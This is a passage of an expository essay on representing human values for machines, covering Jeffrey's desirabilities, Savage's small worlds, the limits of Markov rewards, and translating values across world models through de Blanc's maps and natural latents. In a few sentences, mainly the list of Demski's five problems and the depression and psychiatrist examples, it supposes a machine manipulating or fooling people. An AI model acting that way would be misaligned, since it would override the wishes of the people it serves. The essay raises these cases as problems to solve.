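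Demski builds on the version of this theory that Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker developed, because it starts from what an agent can think about. A table and a quark have equal standing, since the agent infers both from experience. The theory doesn't need complete possible worlds. A world would be a proposition that left nothing out, but the Jeffrey-Bolker axioms assume that any proposition can be made more detailed. Demski finds it hard to believe that humans have even an approximate utility function, but much easier to believe that they "have expectations on propositions".

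He also argues that the theory allows preferences that reductive utility rules out. Suppose you get a utility of 10 if you ever press a button and −10 if you never do. A program that reads the history of the universe day by day can output 10 as soon as it finds a press. If there is no press, it will search forever, so no program can compute this utility function for every possible history.

An agent that assigns desirability to propositions needs only a probability that it will ever press the button. If it puts the chance of never pressing at 10%, its situation is worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−10) = 8. If it had given a 45% chance to pressing on the first day and that day passes without a press, the chance of never pressing rises to 0.1/0.55, or about 18%, and the value falls to about 6.4. The agent can keep updating like this without computing the utility of a complete history.

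A critical reviewer of Demski's essay accepted that utility functions over physical states have a problem with their inputs, but thought the Jeffrey-Bolker theory only hints at a solution. A full solution would have to specify the language of the propositions and how observations change their desirability. The reviewer also doubted that using propositions makes uncomputable preferences manageable. If the button gets pressed when a randomly chosen computer program halts, a computer can simulate each day, but no computer can calculate the probability that the button ever gets pressed.

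Demski later wrote that he had set up a false dichotomy for illustration and combined three separate points: beliefs can be about propositions without requiring complete worlds, desirability can attach to propositions too, and uncomputable utility functions look less strange from this point of view. Only the second point bears on Martin, and it doesn't depend on the dispute about computability.

Propositions and latent variables are closely related, since a proposition such as "Dana is happy" can describe the value of a latent variable. The main difference is that a function over latent variables needs values for all the relevant variables before it returns a number, whereas Jeffrey's desirabilities apply to descriptions at any level of detail.

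### What abstraction costs

Suppose Martin is deciding whether to buy a car or a bus pass. The car is worth 10 to him if fuel is cheap and 2 if it is expensive, and the bus pass is worth 5 either way.

Leonard Savage's decision theory, published in 1954, separates three things in a choice like this. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, states are features of the world that the person cannot control, such as the price of fuel. Outcomes are the good or bad results that matter to him. An act is a function that gives an outcome for each state, and its expected utility is

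U(f) = Σ P(s) u(f(s)),

where f(s) is the outcome of act f in state s. Savage proved that if someone's preferences among acts satisfy his axioms, they determine both the probabilities and, up to the choice of scale, the utilities.

If Martin thinks that cheap and expensive fuel are equally likely, the car is worth ½ × 10 + ½ × 2 = 6, and he prefers it to the pass. If he then reads that the chance of cheap fuel is only 25%, the car is worth ¼ × 10 + ¾ × 2 = 4, and he prefers the pass. His preference has flipped although none of the underlying values has changed. But if his world model is too coarse to include fuel prices, its only variable is "owning a car", and the utility of that variable has dropped from 6 to 4 although nothing in the model explains the drop.

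One of Savage's axioms, State Neutrality, excludes models like this. It requires that a person's preferences between outcomes not depend on the state in which those outcomes occur. Martin prefers a car to a pass when fuel is cheap and the reverse when it is expensive, so "owning a car" is too coarse to be an outcome. He should replace it with two outcomes, "owning a car with cheap fuel" and "owning a car with expensive fuel".

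This repair causes another problem, because Savage's theorem requires preferences over every possible assignment of outcomes to states. One of these assigns "owning a car with cheap fuel" to the state in which fuel is expensive, which is an act Martin could not perform. The more detail the outcomes contain, the more of these impossible acts there are.

There is also no obvious place to stop. The value of a car with cheap fuel depends on whether Martin keeps his job, which depends on other things. Savage realised that a complete analysis would require a person to choose one plan for his whole life, considering every possible state of the world. A "small world" is a simplified decision problem whose outcomes, such as owning a car, are really uncertain prospects in the larger world. Ken Binmore (2017), in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, points out that Savage thought it "preposterous"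 and "utterly ridiculous" to apply the theory outside a small world, and complains that modern Bayesians apply it everywhere.

Savage found that a small world can satisfy all his axioms and still misrepresent the person. Suppose Martin values a car at 10 if fuel is cheap and 2 if it is expensive, and values winning nothing at 0. One lottery ticket wins a car if fuel turns out to be cheap, and another wins a car if it turns out to be expensive. Martin thinks the two are equally likely, so the tickets are worth ½ × 10 = 5 and ½ × 2 = 1 to him. An observer who treats "a car" as a single outcome worth 6 will explain these values exactly by giving cheap fuel a probability of 5/6, since 6 × 5/6 = 5 and 6 × 1/6 = 1, even though Martin's actual probability is ½.

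Adding a bus pass to the prizes would reveal the mistake, because Martin would then violate State Neutrality. An observer can test whether a small world is too small only by offering prizes whose values depend on fuel in different ways. Savage thought people were unlikely to be misled this way in practice, though he couldn't give a usable test for when a small world was safe.

### Jeffrey's averaging rule

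Jeffrey's theory has no special class of outcomes, so Martin can assign a desirability to "Martin buys a car" without mentioning fuel. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives his rule as

Des(p) = Σ Des(pᵢ) P(pᵢ | p),

where p₁, p₂ and so on are mutually exclusive ways for p to be true that together cover every case. For the car, this gives 10 × P(cheap | car) + 2 × P(dear | car), which is 6 at even odds and 4 when cheap fuel has a 25% chance. The drop from 6 to 4 is what the rule requires when the probabilities change.

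The 10 can also be an average. If a car with cheap fuel is worth 12 when Martin keeps his distant job and 8 when he finds one nearby, and the two are equally likely, the car's desirability is 10. He can describe the possibilities in as much or as little detail as he likes, and the numbers at different levels of detail will be consistent. He also never has to consider a car with cheap fuel in a world where fuel is expensive, because the theory leaves out propositions he thinks are impossible.

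The drawback is that preferences no longer determine the probabilities and desirabilities. Here are two accounts of Martin that rank everything in the same order.

| | First account | Second account |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of cheap fuel if he buys the car | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Car with cheap fuel | 10 | 7.5 |
| Car with dear fuel | 2 | 3 |
| Car | 6 | 6 |
| Bus pass | 5 | about 5.45 |

To get the second account from the first, we replace each desirability x with 12x/(x + 6), multiply each probability by x + 6, and rescale the probabilities to add up to 1. If every desirability is above −6, the two accounts agree on every comparison Martin could make, however detailed, but they still differ on whether cheap fuel is more likely than expensive fuel if he buys the car.

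This matters if a machine combines Martin's desirabilities with its own better forecasts. Suppose it correctly forecasts a 45% chance of cheap fuel. On the first account, the car is worth 5.6 and the pass 5, so the machine should buy the car. On the second, the car is worth about 5.03 and the pass about 5.45, so it should buy the pass. The machine could not determine from Martin's preferences which account to use.

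The encyclopedia describes two remedies. James Joyce adds conditions on the person's judgments about which propositions are more likely, and Richard Bradley extends the theory to preferences about conditional statements. With Joyce's approach, the machine would need evidence about what Martin believes as well as what he prefers. It seems reasonable to ask Martin how likely he thinks cheap fuel is, though economists who accept only preferences as evidence will dislike this.

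### When the inputs change with the task

Savage thought choosing a small world took judgment and experience, and he couldn't give general rules for it. Mark Ho and colleagues studied how people make a similar choice in *People Construct Simplified Mental Representations to Plan*, published in *Nature* in 2022. They asked people to plan routes through mazes on a screen and report how aware they had been of each obstacle. In the researchers' model, the value of a simplified maze is the quality of the plan it leads to, minus a penalty for each obstacle the planner has to keep in mind. An obstacle is worth including only if it improves the plan by more than that penalty. In preregistered experiments, people reported more awareness of the obstacles that the model predicted they would include.

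If people also simplify in this way in everyday choices, the inputs to Martin's utility function will vary with the task. He may think about fuel when he compares cars and about his brother when he plans a weekend. Leaving variables out is harmless when they don't depend on the choice, because lazy evaluation would omit them too. It is also harmless when his coarse values are averages of finer ones, since Jeffrey's rule then connects the values he uses in different tasks. An observer who saw the car's utility fall from 6 to 4 should check whether Martin's beliefs about fuel had changed before concluding that his values had. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* relies on the similar idea that some values derive from others.

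But a person may also leave out something that matters because thinking about it takes effort. Suppose Martin buys the bus pass without considering that a car would let him visit his brother every week. If he then plans a weekend and wishes he had a car, his two small worlds conflict. There might be a larger model in which both considerations have fixed weights, so that the first choice was a mistake. Or the weights might exist only within each task, in which case Martin has a separate utility function for each small world and nothing makes them consistent. The maze experiments don't show which is true, because the researchers supplied both the complete maze and the goal.

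## Values that depend on history and not only on states

Much of what people care about depends on what happened earlier, not only on how things stand at one moment. Martin wants to keep his promises, and whether he does depends on what he promised. He thinks his brother deserves a promotion because of his past work. He would mind if his chess club rigged the vote for chairman, even if the right person won. He also doesn't want to eat his favourite meal every night, so whether he wants it tonight depends on what he has eaten recently.

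A utility function over complete histories can take all of this into account, but saying that Martin has one doesn't rule out any behavior. The reward functions used in reinforcement learning are usually more restrictive.

The restriction depends on the Markov property. A description of the world has this property if, once you know the present state, knowing the past would not help you predict the future. For a ball in flight, position and velocity together have the property, but position alone does not, because you would need to know where the ball was a moment ago to tell which way it is moving. A Markov reward function likewise depends only on the latest step, meaning the current state, the agent's action and perhaps the next state.

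Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh find it reasonable to assume that a present state containing everything relevant to predicting the future also contains everything relevant to comparing possible futures. This is doubtful for human values. Suppose Martin promised his aunt, who has since died, that he would never sell her piano. The promise matters to whether he should sell it, even if we don't need to know about it to predict what will happen if he does.

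### A goal that no Markov reward can express

Martin has two nieces, Ada and Bea, and visits them on alternate weekends. At each visit he brings either a present or nothing. He doesn't mind which, as long as he treats them the same.

The two states, visiting Ada and visiting Bea, alternate whatever he does. A policy specifies whether he brings a present in each state, so there are four policies. Let a₁ be the reward for bringing Ada a present and a₀ the reward for bringing her nothing, and let b₁ and b₀ be the same for Bea. Later rewards usually count for less, so we multiply the reward at each successive visit by another factor of γ, a number between 0 and 1. If he visits Ada first and K stands for 1 + γ² + γ⁴ + …, the totals are as follows.

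| Policy | Total reward |
|---|---|
| Presents for both | K(a₁ + γb₁) |
| Presents for neither | K(a₀ + γb₀) |
| Presents for Ada only | K(a₁ + γb₀) |
| Presents for Bea only | K(a₀ + γb₁) |

The totals for "both" and "neither" add up to K(a₁ + a₀ + γb₁ + γb₀), and so do the totals for "Ada only" and "Bea only". If both fair policies ranked above both unfair ones, the fair pair would have the larger sum. So no choice of the four rewards can express what Martin wants.

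In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) use the reverse of this example, in which the agent has to act differently in the two states. They suppose that a designer divides policies into acceptable and unacceptable ones, and prove that in some environments no Markov reward can express some sets of acceptable policies. In another example, an agent on a grid may move in any direction as long as it always moves in the same one.

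They also tested how common such goals are. For each setting they drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, most with four states and three actions, and ran an algorithm that finds a suitable reward if there is one. In nearly every setting it found no reward for some of the sets, and this happened more often when the acceptable policies were less alike. But the sets were random, so the experiment doesn't show how many human goals have no suitable reward.

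A Markov reward can always single out one policy as the best by rewarding its actions, but the ranking of the other policies matters too, because a machine may be unable to follow the best one. Martin could reward presents, which would put "both" at the top. But the same reward ranks "Ada only" above "neither", so a machine that could afford only one present would buy it and treat the nieces unequally. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, insist on the whole ranking for a similar reason. Learning algorithms often can't find the best policy in a complex environment, so it matters how the reward ranks the others.

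### The fifth axiom

Martin's wish to treat his nieces alike is compatible with the four von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms, since we can assign a utility of 1 to histories in which he does and 0 to the rest. Representing preferences with a Markov reward must therefore require more than these axioms.

The reward hypothesis, proposed by the computer scientist Richard Sutton, holds that all goals can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a single numerical reward. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Michael Bowling, John Martin and colleagues, 2023) examines when preferences over lotteries of histories can be represented this way. If the reward may depend on everything that has happened, the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms are enough, because we can define the reward for a step as the amount it adds to the utility of the history so far. However, calculating this reward may require remembering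 the whole history. The paper proves that a Markov reward exists if and only if the preferences also satisfy a fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference.

Let A and B be two ways things could go, and let t be an event that might come first. The axiom requires that putting t first multiply the difference between A and B by some number γ(t) from 0 to 1:

u(t, then A) − u(t, then B) = γ(t) × [u(A) − u(B)].

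Bowling and colleagues state this condition without utilities, as indifference between two lotteries. When γ(t) = 1, the person must be indifferent between a fair coin toss between "t, then A" and B, and a fair coin toss between "t, then B" and A.

Promises can violate this axiom. Let t be Martin's promise to take Ada to the zoo on Saturday, A the trip to the zoo, and B a day's fishing. Suppose Martin can choose between two coin tosses. The first leads either to a promise that he keeps or to fishing with no promise. The second leads either to a promise that he breaks by going fishing or to the zoo with no promise. The promise, the zoo and the fishing are equally likely in both, so under the axiom he should be indifferent. But Martin prefers fishing if he has made no promise and the zoo if he has, so he prefers the first toss. Other values of γ(t) don't help, because the promise reverses his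 preference, and multiplying a difference in utility by a number from 0 to 1 can't turn it from negative to positive.

A taste for variety has the same structure. Martin prefers curry to noodles unless he had curry yesterday.

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh study a weaker condition called memorylessness, under which the past never changes which of two futures is better. They prove that memoryless preferences have a utility of the form

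u(t, then τ) = r(t) + m(t) × u(τ),

where τ is whatever follows t, r(t) is a reward, and m(t) is a positive multiplier on everything that comes later. Suppose Martin hears a lecture about ancient Rome on the train there. It is dull, so r = −1, but it doubles the value of everything he sees afterwards, so m = 2. (His model has no variable for what he knows about Rome.) The lecture makes the sights matter more without changing which of them he would rather see.

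Ordinary sums of rewards have no such multiplier, and to remove it Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh need a stronger axiom, additivity. Bowling and colleagues proved that memorylessness is equivalent to their own fifth axiom if γ(t) can be any non-negative number, so the multiplier has the same function as the discount. It still can't reverse a preference the way a promise does.

A sum of rewards can still capture part of how something happens. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh contrast chess, where only the final result counts, with figure skating, where the whole performance does. Under a sum of rewards, a skater can earn marks for each jump but can't lose marks for repeating one unless the state records the earlier jumps.

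A preference for fair procedure can conflict even with the original four axioms. Suppose Martin has one spare theatre ticket for his two nieces and is indifferent between giving it to Ada and giving it to Bea. Independence implies that he is also indifferent between choosing one of them himself and tossing a coin, but he may well prefer the toss because it gives both nieces a chance. As with the Allais choices, we can keep the axiom by distinguishing more outcomes, such as "Ada wins the ticket in a fair toss" and "Martin picks Ada", but these outcomes already contain some history.

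### Several goals, caution and freedom

Skalse and Abate looked at three kinds of goal that people often have and asked when a Markov reward can express them.

Someone may have several goals, each with its own reward. Skalse and Abate proved that if any single Markov reward reproduces a ranking based on several rewards, then a weighted sum of those rewards does too. Suppose Martin wants whichever niece is worse off to do as well as possible. No weighted sum gives this ranking, except in special cases, such as when the same niece is always worse off. Martin has to remember which niece has had fewer treats, but for any Markov reward, some policy that ignores the past maximises the expected total. With a few trivial exceptions, the theorem also shows that no single Markov reward can represent giving one goal absolute priority over another, or pursuing one only after another has reached a threshold.

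People are also cautious about risking totals. Martin might prefer five good years for certain to an even chance of eleven or none, although the gamble averages 5.5. Economists represent this with a utility function that rises less steeply as the total grows. Skalse and Abate proved that no other reward for each year has this curve built into its totals. If two Markov rewards rank all conceivable histories in the same order, and the discount factor is at least 0.5, then one's totals are a positive multiple of the other's plus a constant, so the two rewards lead to the same choices among gambles.

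Finally, Martin may want Dana to be able to move back home, whether or not she ever does. Skalse and Abate call such goals modal because they concern what is possible. In a single known environment, a designer can list the states from which Dana could return and reward those. But a change in the visa rules would make the list wrong. Skalse and Abate proved that no single ordinary reward expresses a modal goal in every environment, unless the goal doesn't really depend on what is possible. Adding a record of the past doesn't solve this, but adding a variable for "Dana is free to return" would.

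### Putting the past into the state

The standard reply to most of these results is that the state was too small. If the state includes what Martin did at his last visit, he can get a reward of 1 for repeating it and 0 otherwise. Both fair policies then earn 1 at every visit after the first, and both unfair ones earn nothing. For some cautious goals, Bowling and colleagues similarly suggest that the designer expand the state to include relevant past rewards.

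This is a good reply for many human values, because people's world models already contain such variables. "Martin owes Ada a trip to the zoo" describes the present, but it is true because of something he said last week. "Stolen", "deserved" and "her turn" also depend on the past, since a stolen bicycle can be physically identical to one that its rider bought. So if the attributes in the formula f(x) = U(L₁(x), …, Lₙ(x)) include kept promises, x has to be a history of the world rather than its physical state at one moment.

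The size of the state depends on how much of the past it has to contain. Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2023) observe in *Remembering to Be Fair* that fairness often depends on the history of a series of decisions, and often needs checking along the way as well as at the end. If Martin wants Ada and Bea to have had equally many presents over the years, he needs a running tally, which could grow without limit. *Past-Discounting is Key for Learning Markovian Fairness with Long Horizons* (2025) proposes a memory in which older events count for less. For example, Martin could multiply each niece's tally by 0.9 at every visit and then add 1 if she gets a present, which would keep the tally below 10 however many visits he made. This seems sensible for presents, but a promise to a dying aunt should not become less binding just because time has passed.

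If we don't know which parts of the past matter, the number of possible states grows very quickly. After ten visits there are 1,024 possible records of who got presents, and after a hundred there are more than 10³⁰. A machine that learned a separate reward for each record would almost never see the same record twice. Abel and colleagues give this kind of growth as one reason to study Markov rewards. A model that kept every record would also no longer be usefully abstract. If the state is the complete history, a reward function can fit any behaviour.

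Designers can instead change the form of the goal. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) compares many such forms. Reward machines, which add a small device that tracks selected events, can express a goal like Martin's. So can linear temporal logic, whose formulas describe what must always or eventually happen. But when the environment and the policies are deterministic, a formula of this logic can only divide policies into those that satisfy it and those that don't, so a formula that requires keeping every promise can't rank breaking a small one above breaking a large one.

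Miura (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, keeps the rewards Markov but allows several at once, and proves that these can characterise every set of deterministic policies apart from degenerate cases. For the nieces, one reward could count presents to Ada minus presents to Bea, and another could count presents to Bea minus presents to Ada, with an adjustment for discounting. A policy would be acceptable if neither total was negative. According to Bowling and colleagues, using several rewards in this way violates at least one of the five axioms.

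### Reward as a notation

*The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) compares a reward function to a sentence. The numbers are its syntax, and its meaning is a preference over ways of behaving. A reward of 7 means nothing by itself, and two reward functions with different numbers can have the same meaning, just as a sentence can mean the same thing in the active and passive voice.

One of their examples is a runner who wants to finish a marathon in under four hours and rewards herself whenever she beats the previous day's time. The best way to collect these rewards is to slow down and speed up repeatedly. If she also penalises herself for getting slower, in the right proportion, the gains and losses cancel, and her best training plan is the same as it was without the rewards and penalties.

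On this view, the result about Ada and Bea concerns the limits of a notation. Martin has a clear preference about how to behave, but Markov rewards over two states cannot express it. Abel and Ho compare other notations by what they can express and how easy they are to compute with. Markov rewards remain popular partly because efficient planning methods work well with them, but *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) warns that anyone who writes a goal as a Markov reward forces it to satisfy all five axioms, and should ask whether that is appropriate.

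Someone's preferences over behaviour may also not fully specify their values. Suppose Martin keeps his promises because he owes it to people, while his neighbour keeps hers because people would gossip if she didn't. In a village where everybody gossips, they may rank every policy in the same order, so the same reward function is right for both. If they both moved to a city of strangers, only Martin would still have a reason to keep his promises.

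## Carrying values over from one world model to another

A machine with a better world model than Martin's still has to find what "Dana is happy" corresponds to in its own model. Wentworth calls this the pointers problem. To Martin, "Dana is happy" feels like a fact about a real person rather than part of a model, and the variable seems to point to that fact.

In *The Pointers Problem*, Wentworth asks which functions of which variables, if any, correspond to the things a person values, and what "correspond" means. He argues that without an answer, we can't define what it would mean for a machine to learn someone's values. Learning them would be like learning to imitate a text-search program without access to any text.

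Wentworth describes a dilemma over which world model the machine should use. If it uses Martin's, it will share his mistakes. For example, if he thinks fevers come from bad air, it will open a window when Dana is ill. If it uses its own, that model will include bacteria but may have no variable for "Dana is happy", which Martin's utility function needs as an input.

Asking Martin to rank the machine's possible actions doesn't avoid the dilemma, because he would predict their results with his own model. Some actions might not fit into that model at all. Wentworth's example is genetic engineering, which a premodern thinker's world model didn't include.

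### Related problems

Demski's follow-up to *The Pointers Problem*, published in 2021, separates five problems that readers of Wentworth's essay had tended to run together.

- Ontology mismatch: even a perfect record of Martin's values would use his variables, and the machine has different ones. Demski takes this to be Wentworth's main subject.
- Amplified values: Martin can examine only a small part of any possible future. A machine that searched for futures he would rate highly might find ones that look good to him and are terrible. Its designers therefore need to define what it would mean for him to evaluate a future more thoroughly than he can.
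- Compressed pointers: nobody can write out a person's values in full, so designers have to give the machine a small amount of information from which it can learn the rest.
- Identifiability: many combinations of values and beliefs fit the same behaviour.
- Manipulation: a machine that is still uncertain about Martin's values may find it easier to change them than to satisfy them.

Ontology mismatch can arise for ordinary concepts. People talk about depression as a single hidden condition, but Demski notes that many psychologists think it is a set of phenomena that reinforce one another. A machine that models all these phenomena in detail, but has no variable for depression, should be able to help people more effectively than someone with the cruder concept could. But if people ask it to get rid of depression, it has to work out what they mean in terms of those phenomena. It shouldn't settle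 for convincing them that depression has been cured, and going back to their model would waste its knowledge.

### De Blanc's map

In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011), Peter de Blanc made an early proposal for translating values. He imagines an agent that understands classical physics. Its designers gave it the goal of keeping a region at a certain temperature, which they specified through the movement of atoms. When the agent adopts a quantum model in which atoms are not clearly defined objects, its goal no longer has a clear meaning.

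De Blanc's solution is to translate each state of the new model into the old one and use the old utilities. The translation is a stochastic map φ, which means that it assigns each new state s a probability distribution over old states. If φ(t | s) is the probability it gives to the old state t, the utility of s is

U_new(s) = Σ φ(t | s) U(t).

The method chooses φ by comparing the structure of the two models. Each model predicts how an action changes the state and what the agent will observe.

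1. Start with a state in the new model and translate it into the old one.
2. Use the old model to predict the result of an action, and translate the result back with a second map.
3. Compare this with what the new model predicts directly.
4. Make the same comparison starting from the old model, and compare the predicted observations too.
5. Choose the two maps that make the total difference as small as possible.

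De Blanc tested this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four squares and discovers that there are five. The agent can move left or right, and it can see only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or in between. A computer search found a map that matches each end to the same end of the old corridor, the second square to the old second, and the fourth to the old third. The middle square maps to the old second square with probability 0.503 and to the old third with probability 0.496. The agent wanted to stand at the right end, so the right end of the new corridor gets a utility of 1 and every other square gets 0, as one would expect.

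This goal was easy to translate because the map matched the ends with certainty. If the agent had instead wanted to stand on the third of the four squares, the same map would give the new fourth square a utility of 1 and the middle square a utility of 0.496. The original goal doesn't imply that standing on the middle square is about half as good as standing on the fourth.

The same thing can happen with human values. Suppose a woman's model has two states for a patient, "alive" with a utility of 1 and "dead" with a utility of 0. She then learns that machines can sustain a body after its brain has stopped functioning. The body is warm and has a pulse, like a living patient's, but will never respond to anything again. If the map assigns this new state half to "alive" and half to "dead", the new state's utility is ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = 0.5.

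A utility of 0.5 means that she is indifferent between this state and a coin toss between life and death. But the number comes from the map, not from any preference she stated, and it could change while her values stayed the same. If most of the observations in the two models concerned warmth and pulse, the sustained body would resemble a living one more closely, and the map might give it 0.9. If most of them concerned responses to speech and touch, the map might give it 0.1.

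She may also think being kept going like this is worse than death. No map of this kind can represent that view, because the new utility is an average of the old ones and can't fall below the lowest of them.

De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and too slow for large models. He suggests finding out how people reinterpret their own values when their understanding of the world changes. The woman would probably ask why being alive mattered to her, and the answer isn't in the two utilities or the map.

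Demski develops Wentworth's example of ghosts to make a similar point. In the example, people try to keep their ancestors' ghosts happy, and they use this to explain why they should be honest and shouldn't murder their relatives. If they learn that there are no ghosts, they might keep these values and drop the explanation. They might drop everything the ghosts had justified and keep only things like physical pleasure and beauty. Or they might try to work out which of the values they would have held without believing in ghosts.

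A machine with a good model of them might predict which of these they would do. But they may not trust their reaction to such a shock, and may want to think carefully before anyone treats it as their real view. Demski considers this need for philosophical help the essence of the ontology mismatch problem.

### Natural latents

In some cases, translating between world models might involve no choices. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) gives conditions under which one agent's latent variable must be a function of another's.

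Let X₁ and X₂ be two parts of the world that Martin and a machine can both observe, such as two well-separated portions of the gas in a container. Let Λ be a latent variable in Martin's model and Λ′ one in the machine's. The theorem uses three conditions.

- Agreement on observables: both models assign the same probabilities to every combination of X₁ and X₂.
- Mediation: the latent variable accounts for everything that connects X₁ and X₂. Once you know its value, learning about X₁ doesn't help you predict X₂. In symbols, P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) P(X₂ | Λ), and the same must hold for Λ′ in the machine's model.
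- Redundancy: X₁ alone is enough to determine Λ, and so is X₂. There are functions f₁ and f₂ such that Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂).

A latent variable that satisfies both mediation and redundancy is a natural latent. The standard example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium. You can measure the temperature precisely from either of two portions of the gas, so redundancy holds approximately. Once you know the temperature, the motion of the molecules in one portion doesn't help you predict the motion of those in the other, so mediation also holds approximately.

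Wentworth and Lorell consider two models that agree on the observables and whose latents, Λ and Λ′, both satisfy mediation. They prove that Λ is a function of every such Λ′ the machine could use if and only if Λ is a natural latent.

The proof that a natural latent is sufficient starts from the fact that the machine's latent accounts for everything connecting X₁ and X₂, so it must contain any information they share. Each portion of the gas determines the temperature, so the temperature is shared information. The machine's latent must therefore determine the temperature, even if the machine has no word for it.

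Redundancy is necessary because the machine could use X₁ itself as its latent variable. This choice satisfies mediation trivially, since X₁ provides no further information about X₂ once you know X₁. Λ is a function of this latent only if X₁ determines Λ. The machine could also use X₂, so X₂ must determine Λ too. These two requirements make up the redundancy condition.

When the theorem applies, we can use it to carry over a utility function. If Λ = g(Λ′), the machine can replace Martin's U(Λ) with U(g(Λ′)). This is de Blanc's method without the probabilities, since each new state corresponds to exactly one old state. If Martin wants his greenhouse at 20 degrees, he can still want this after he learns that heat is molecular motion, and the machine can act on that preference.

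Exact natural latents are rare, so Wentworth and Lorell also prove an approximate version of their theorem. They measure the error in bits, where a fair coin toss has one bit of uncertainty. In one example, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and then does the same with another 1,000 flips. The two batches usually have the same majority. If every bias is equally likely beforehand, seeing one batch leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the majority in the other. The theorem then implies that knowing the coin's bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the majority, on average.

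Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from the few coins that are close to fair, which have about one bit each. Most coins have almost none. A concept like "alive" could behave in the same way. Almost everyone is clearly alive or clearly dead, so a translation could have a tiny average error and still leave the case of the sustained body completely unresolved. A small average error is also less reassuring if a machine's actions make the rare cases common.

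### Trees, ghosts and dignity

Wentworth's example of a concept that does correspond to something in the world was "tree", which roughly meets these conditions. Let X₁ and X₂ be two oaks in different woods, and let Λ be the general characteristics of oaks. You can learn roughly what oaks are like from either tree. Once you know that, the details of one tree won't help you much in predicting the details of the other. The characteristics of oaks are therefore an approximate natural latent, and a machine with a good model of both trees should have some equivalent of them.

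Values about things that don't exist, such as ghosts, are harder to carry over. Suppose a man believes that a ghost in his attic causes both the banging he hears at night and the cold draught on the stairs. A machine makes the same predictions about the banging and the draught but attributes them to a broken window. If "the ghost is active" satisfies mediation and redundancy, the theorem guarantees a translation, which may be "the window is open". This translation preserves everything the man could predict from his variable. But he wants the ghost to be happy, and neither the banging nor the draught determines whether it is. The ghost's happiness isn't a natural latent over these observations, so the theorem doesn't guarantee a translation for it.

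Suppose Martin's brother is in hospital, and Martin wants the staff to treat him with dignity. X₁ could be the way the nurses speak to him, and X₂ could be whether they draw the curtain when he undresses. Polite nurses sometimes forget the curtain, so we can't tell from either observation alone whether they treat him with dignity, and redundancy fails.

We might do better by choosing different observations, such as the opinions of two visitors from the same town. If people in the town share a concept of dignity, either visitor's opinion may reveal how the town in general would judge the treatment. But this natural latent is the town's opinion about dignity, which Martin may think is wrong. He and a neighbour could agree on every prediction, including what everybody in town would say, and still disagree about whether the treatment was dignified, so a theorem about shared predictions can't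 settle their disagreement.

"Dana is happy" seems to fall between the oaks and dignity. Her letters and her phone calls both reveal her mood to some extent, but she can hide it in either. They also share other things, such as news about her job, so her mood doesn't account for everything they have in common.

### What the theorem assumes

The theorem doesn't address half of Wentworth's dilemma, because it applies only where Martin's model predicts as well as the machine's, and part of the problem was that his model predicts badly. Martin can be wrong about medicine and still have a concept of temperature that translates, since the models don't have to agree about everything. But someone whose model contains only "alive" and "dead" would predict that a warm body with a pulse will sooner or later respond, while the machine would predict that the sustained body won't. They disagree about the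 observations that matter, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that their concepts translate.

The theorem is also more useful to someone who is still choosing her concepts than to someone like Martin, whose values already depend on the concepts he has. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that a scientist could check whether her work will carry over to the next theory by building it from natural latents. But AI designers can't choose the human's model, as Wentworth observed in *The Pointers Problem*.

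The theorem also requires the machine to divide its observations into the same two parts as Martin does, and to have latents that account for everything connecting those parts. Even then, the theorem proves only that a translation exists. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that two agents would still have to work out which words refer to which natural latents. They also point out that some pairs of observations have no natural latent. An exact one exists only if some quantity can be determined from X₁ alone and from X₂ alone, and X₁ and X₂ are independent once its value is known.

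In 2021, Demski doubted that translation was the right goal. There may be no good translation, and he would rather the machine failed gracefully than acted on the best one available. He proposes that the machine use whichever model best tracks what the person cares about, according to the person's own beliefs. His example is a psychiatrist who has won a Nobel Prize for a new theory of depression. You might trust her judgement of how depressed someone is more than your own, even if you couldn't follow the theory. You need to believe that her estimates are correlated with the truth. If the target were correlation with your own estimates, a machine could achieve it by fooling you.

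This approach seems better for dignity and for Dana's happiness because it doesn't require Martin and the machine to have equivalent variables. However, it relies on Martin's view of what counts as tracking these things well. Demski accepts this, reasoning that hidden variables may not objectively exist. But a machine could influence Martin's view, so the proposal also needs some solution to the problem of manipulation.

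### Condensation

People have concepts at different levels of generality. Martin has beliefs about Dana, about old friends in general and about people in general, and he values things at each level. The theory of natural latents deals with one latent variable at a time, whereas Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation deals with a whole system of them.

Demski (2025), in a review titled *Condensation*, explains the theory with an information desk. Visitors arrive with one or more questions, and clerks look up the answers in notebooks. Each notebook is tagged with the questions it helps to answer. A clerk has to fetch every notebook with a relevant tag, and the aim is to keep the total text as short as possible. Suppose that questions about fluid mechanics and questions about population dynamics both require differential equations. If each subject's notebook explained them separately, the clerk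 would fetch the same explanation twice for a visitor who asked about both. Putting the explanation in a third notebook with both tags avoids this duplication, and the desk builds up a library of shared concepts in the same way.

In the mathematical version, the questions become "given" variables and the notebooks become latent variables. The score for a set of questions is the total information in the latents that contribute to the answers, which is never less than the information in the answers. A condensation is perfect if it reaches this minimum for every set of questions. Eisenstat proves that if two people have nearly perfect condensations of the same given variables, their latent variables approximately correspond.

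*A Summary of Condensation and Its Relation to Natural Latents* (2026) illustrates this with 36 points on a plane. The points form four clusters, and the clusters form two groups. A model that predicts each point from all the earlier ones scores badly on most subsets of points. A model with variables for the centre of each cluster, the centre of each group and the shape that the clusters share scores much better. A person looking at the points would probably mention the same variables.

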